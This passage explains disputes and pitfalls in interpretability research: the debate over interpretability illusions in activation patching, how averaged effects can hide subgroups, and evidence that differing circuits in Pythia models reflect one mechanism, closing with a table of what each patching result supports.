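In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend distributed alignment search, which several of them developed. They reproduced the main pattern, with an interchange accuracy of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. But they interpret 4% as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 small gets more than 90% of these prompts right.

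They also object that the first measure can suggest success when no answer changes. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference. But this example starts from a near tie. In the experiment, the average logit difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 in favour of the right name, and removing 46.7% of that leaves odds of about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that a contribution of this size matters because three such contributions together would reverse the answer.

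Another objection is that the check that removes the disconnected part would reject a good direction in the small network. That direction is (0, 0, 1), which is good because it isolates the unit that carries the signal. Only its part along the output weights (0, 2, 1), which is (0, 0.4, 0.2), affects the output. Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with that part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

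Their calculation depends on leaving that part at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, it gives an output of 5, so the good direction passes. The misleading direction then passes too, because the part of it that affects the output also lies along (0, 2, 1). Neither version of the check therefore distinguishes the two directions in this network. Comparing with a patch of the whole component avoids this problem, and in GPT-2 small this comparison gave −8% against 46.7%.

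The deeper disagreement is about what counts as part of the mechanism. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel, and that a patch along one direction might separate them. They consider this unlikely, partly because such directions exist even when the weights are random. Wu and colleagues think such structure is a real part of the network and that interpretability methods should find it. On either view, the patch shows what would happen if one signal changed without the other, a change that does not occur on ordinary prompts.

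Makelov and colleagues' second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, is weaker evidence for the illusion. They trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may fit only that pair, and that getting the model to switch to the other prompt's answer does not show how it retrieves facts.

### When an average hides a subgroup

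A patch can also reveal a real mechanism that operates on only some of the prompts. The informal note *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a sparse-autoencoder feature that seemed important in the indirect-object task when its effect was averaged over all prompts. The feature's activations showed that it was involved only when the repeated name came first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".

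Suppose removing a feature lowers the logit difference by 2 for one name order and by 0 for the other. On a balanced dataset the average drop is 1, the same as for a feature whose removal lowers the logit difference by 1 on every prompt. If 90% of the prompts have the first order, the average rises to 1.8, although the model has not changed. Effects of opposite sign can also cancel across prompts, just as they can across positions. In a study of refusal, a dataset that mixes requests about weapons, drugs and fraud could hide a similar pattern.

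The note's other example is steering. A vector's average effect can hide the questions on which it has the opposite of the intended effect, as Tan and colleagues also found. The note's author recommends reporting the variance of the effects as well as the mean. High variance does not identify the subgroup of questions that respond differently, and trying many ways of splitting the data to find it is likely to produce a false discovery. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing a split, such as name order, in advance or by confirming it on new prompts. It also helps to count the prompts that show an effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report that replacing all the heads did less damage than replacing only the circuit on 860 of their 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few extreme cases did not produce that result.

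### Different circuits, same computation

Changing the prompts can also cause the opposite error, making one mechanism look like several. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task. The prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model has to produce the sixth word next.

The researchers changed only how common the words were. They drew the words either from one of four frequency bands, matched for word length, or from a control mix weighted by natural frequency. For each condition and each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they ran an automatic circuit search three times on newly drawn words, which gave 75 circuits. The search removes an edge if replacing its value with the corrupted value does not change the output much.

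The circuits differed between frequency bands, but also between repeated searches in the same band. The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share, divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. The band had a detectable effect in every model, but the effect was small compared with the variation between repeated searches.

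They then tested whether the differences mattered. If the edges found only for rare words performed a computation specific to rare words, adding them to a shared core should mainly improve accuracy on rare words. Instead, edges found for only one condition improved accuracy in the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as in their own. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. Swapping internal activations between bands also indicated that the model used them interchangeably.

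The study therefore found no reliable evidence that the different circuits reflect different mechanisms. As a positive control, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed that six of them used different components for the two rules. The same tests detected the difference in these six models, which makes the negative result more convincing. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave the same overall result as the copying task.

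In the largest model, however, circuits from the two bands of rarer words were 92.1% accurate on the more common words, while circuits from the more common words were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. The paper attributes this gap to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words had more edges, and the gap was mostly in the opposite direction for subject-verb agreement. Even so, a circuit found on common words can be incomplete for rare ones. The main transfer test could also miss advantages smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The study did not test for specialised positions or for features inside components.

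The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide what it is missing. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of every selected component, including edges that the search removed. In these experiments, this practice raised the apparent accuracy of a circuit by up to 85 percentage points.

### What each result supports

A component is a good candidate for a cause of the score on the tested prompts if patching it restores the score, the reverse patch lowers it, and both effects are similar across subgroups chosen beforehand. It need not be the only cause, and weaker results support narrower claims.

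| Result | Claim it supports | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A clean activation restores the score in the corrupted run | The activation is enough to change the answer between these prompts | The component computed the answer |
| A corrupted activation lowers the score in the clean run | The score depends on the activation while the rest of the model is intact | The component is enough by itself |
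| A patch has no effect in one direction | The activation is not enough, or not needed, by itself | The component plays no part |
| The two directions give different effects | The component's effect depends on the rest of the model | A particular other component is its partner or backup |
| A patch along one direction changes the answer | An intervention can change the answer through this direction | The model uses the direction on ordinary prompts |
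| The average effect is positive | The patch raises the score on balance for this mix of prompts | It does so for every kind of prompt |
| Two searches return different circuits that both pass an edge-level test | Each set of edges can perform the task on the prompts tested | The model uses two mechanisms |
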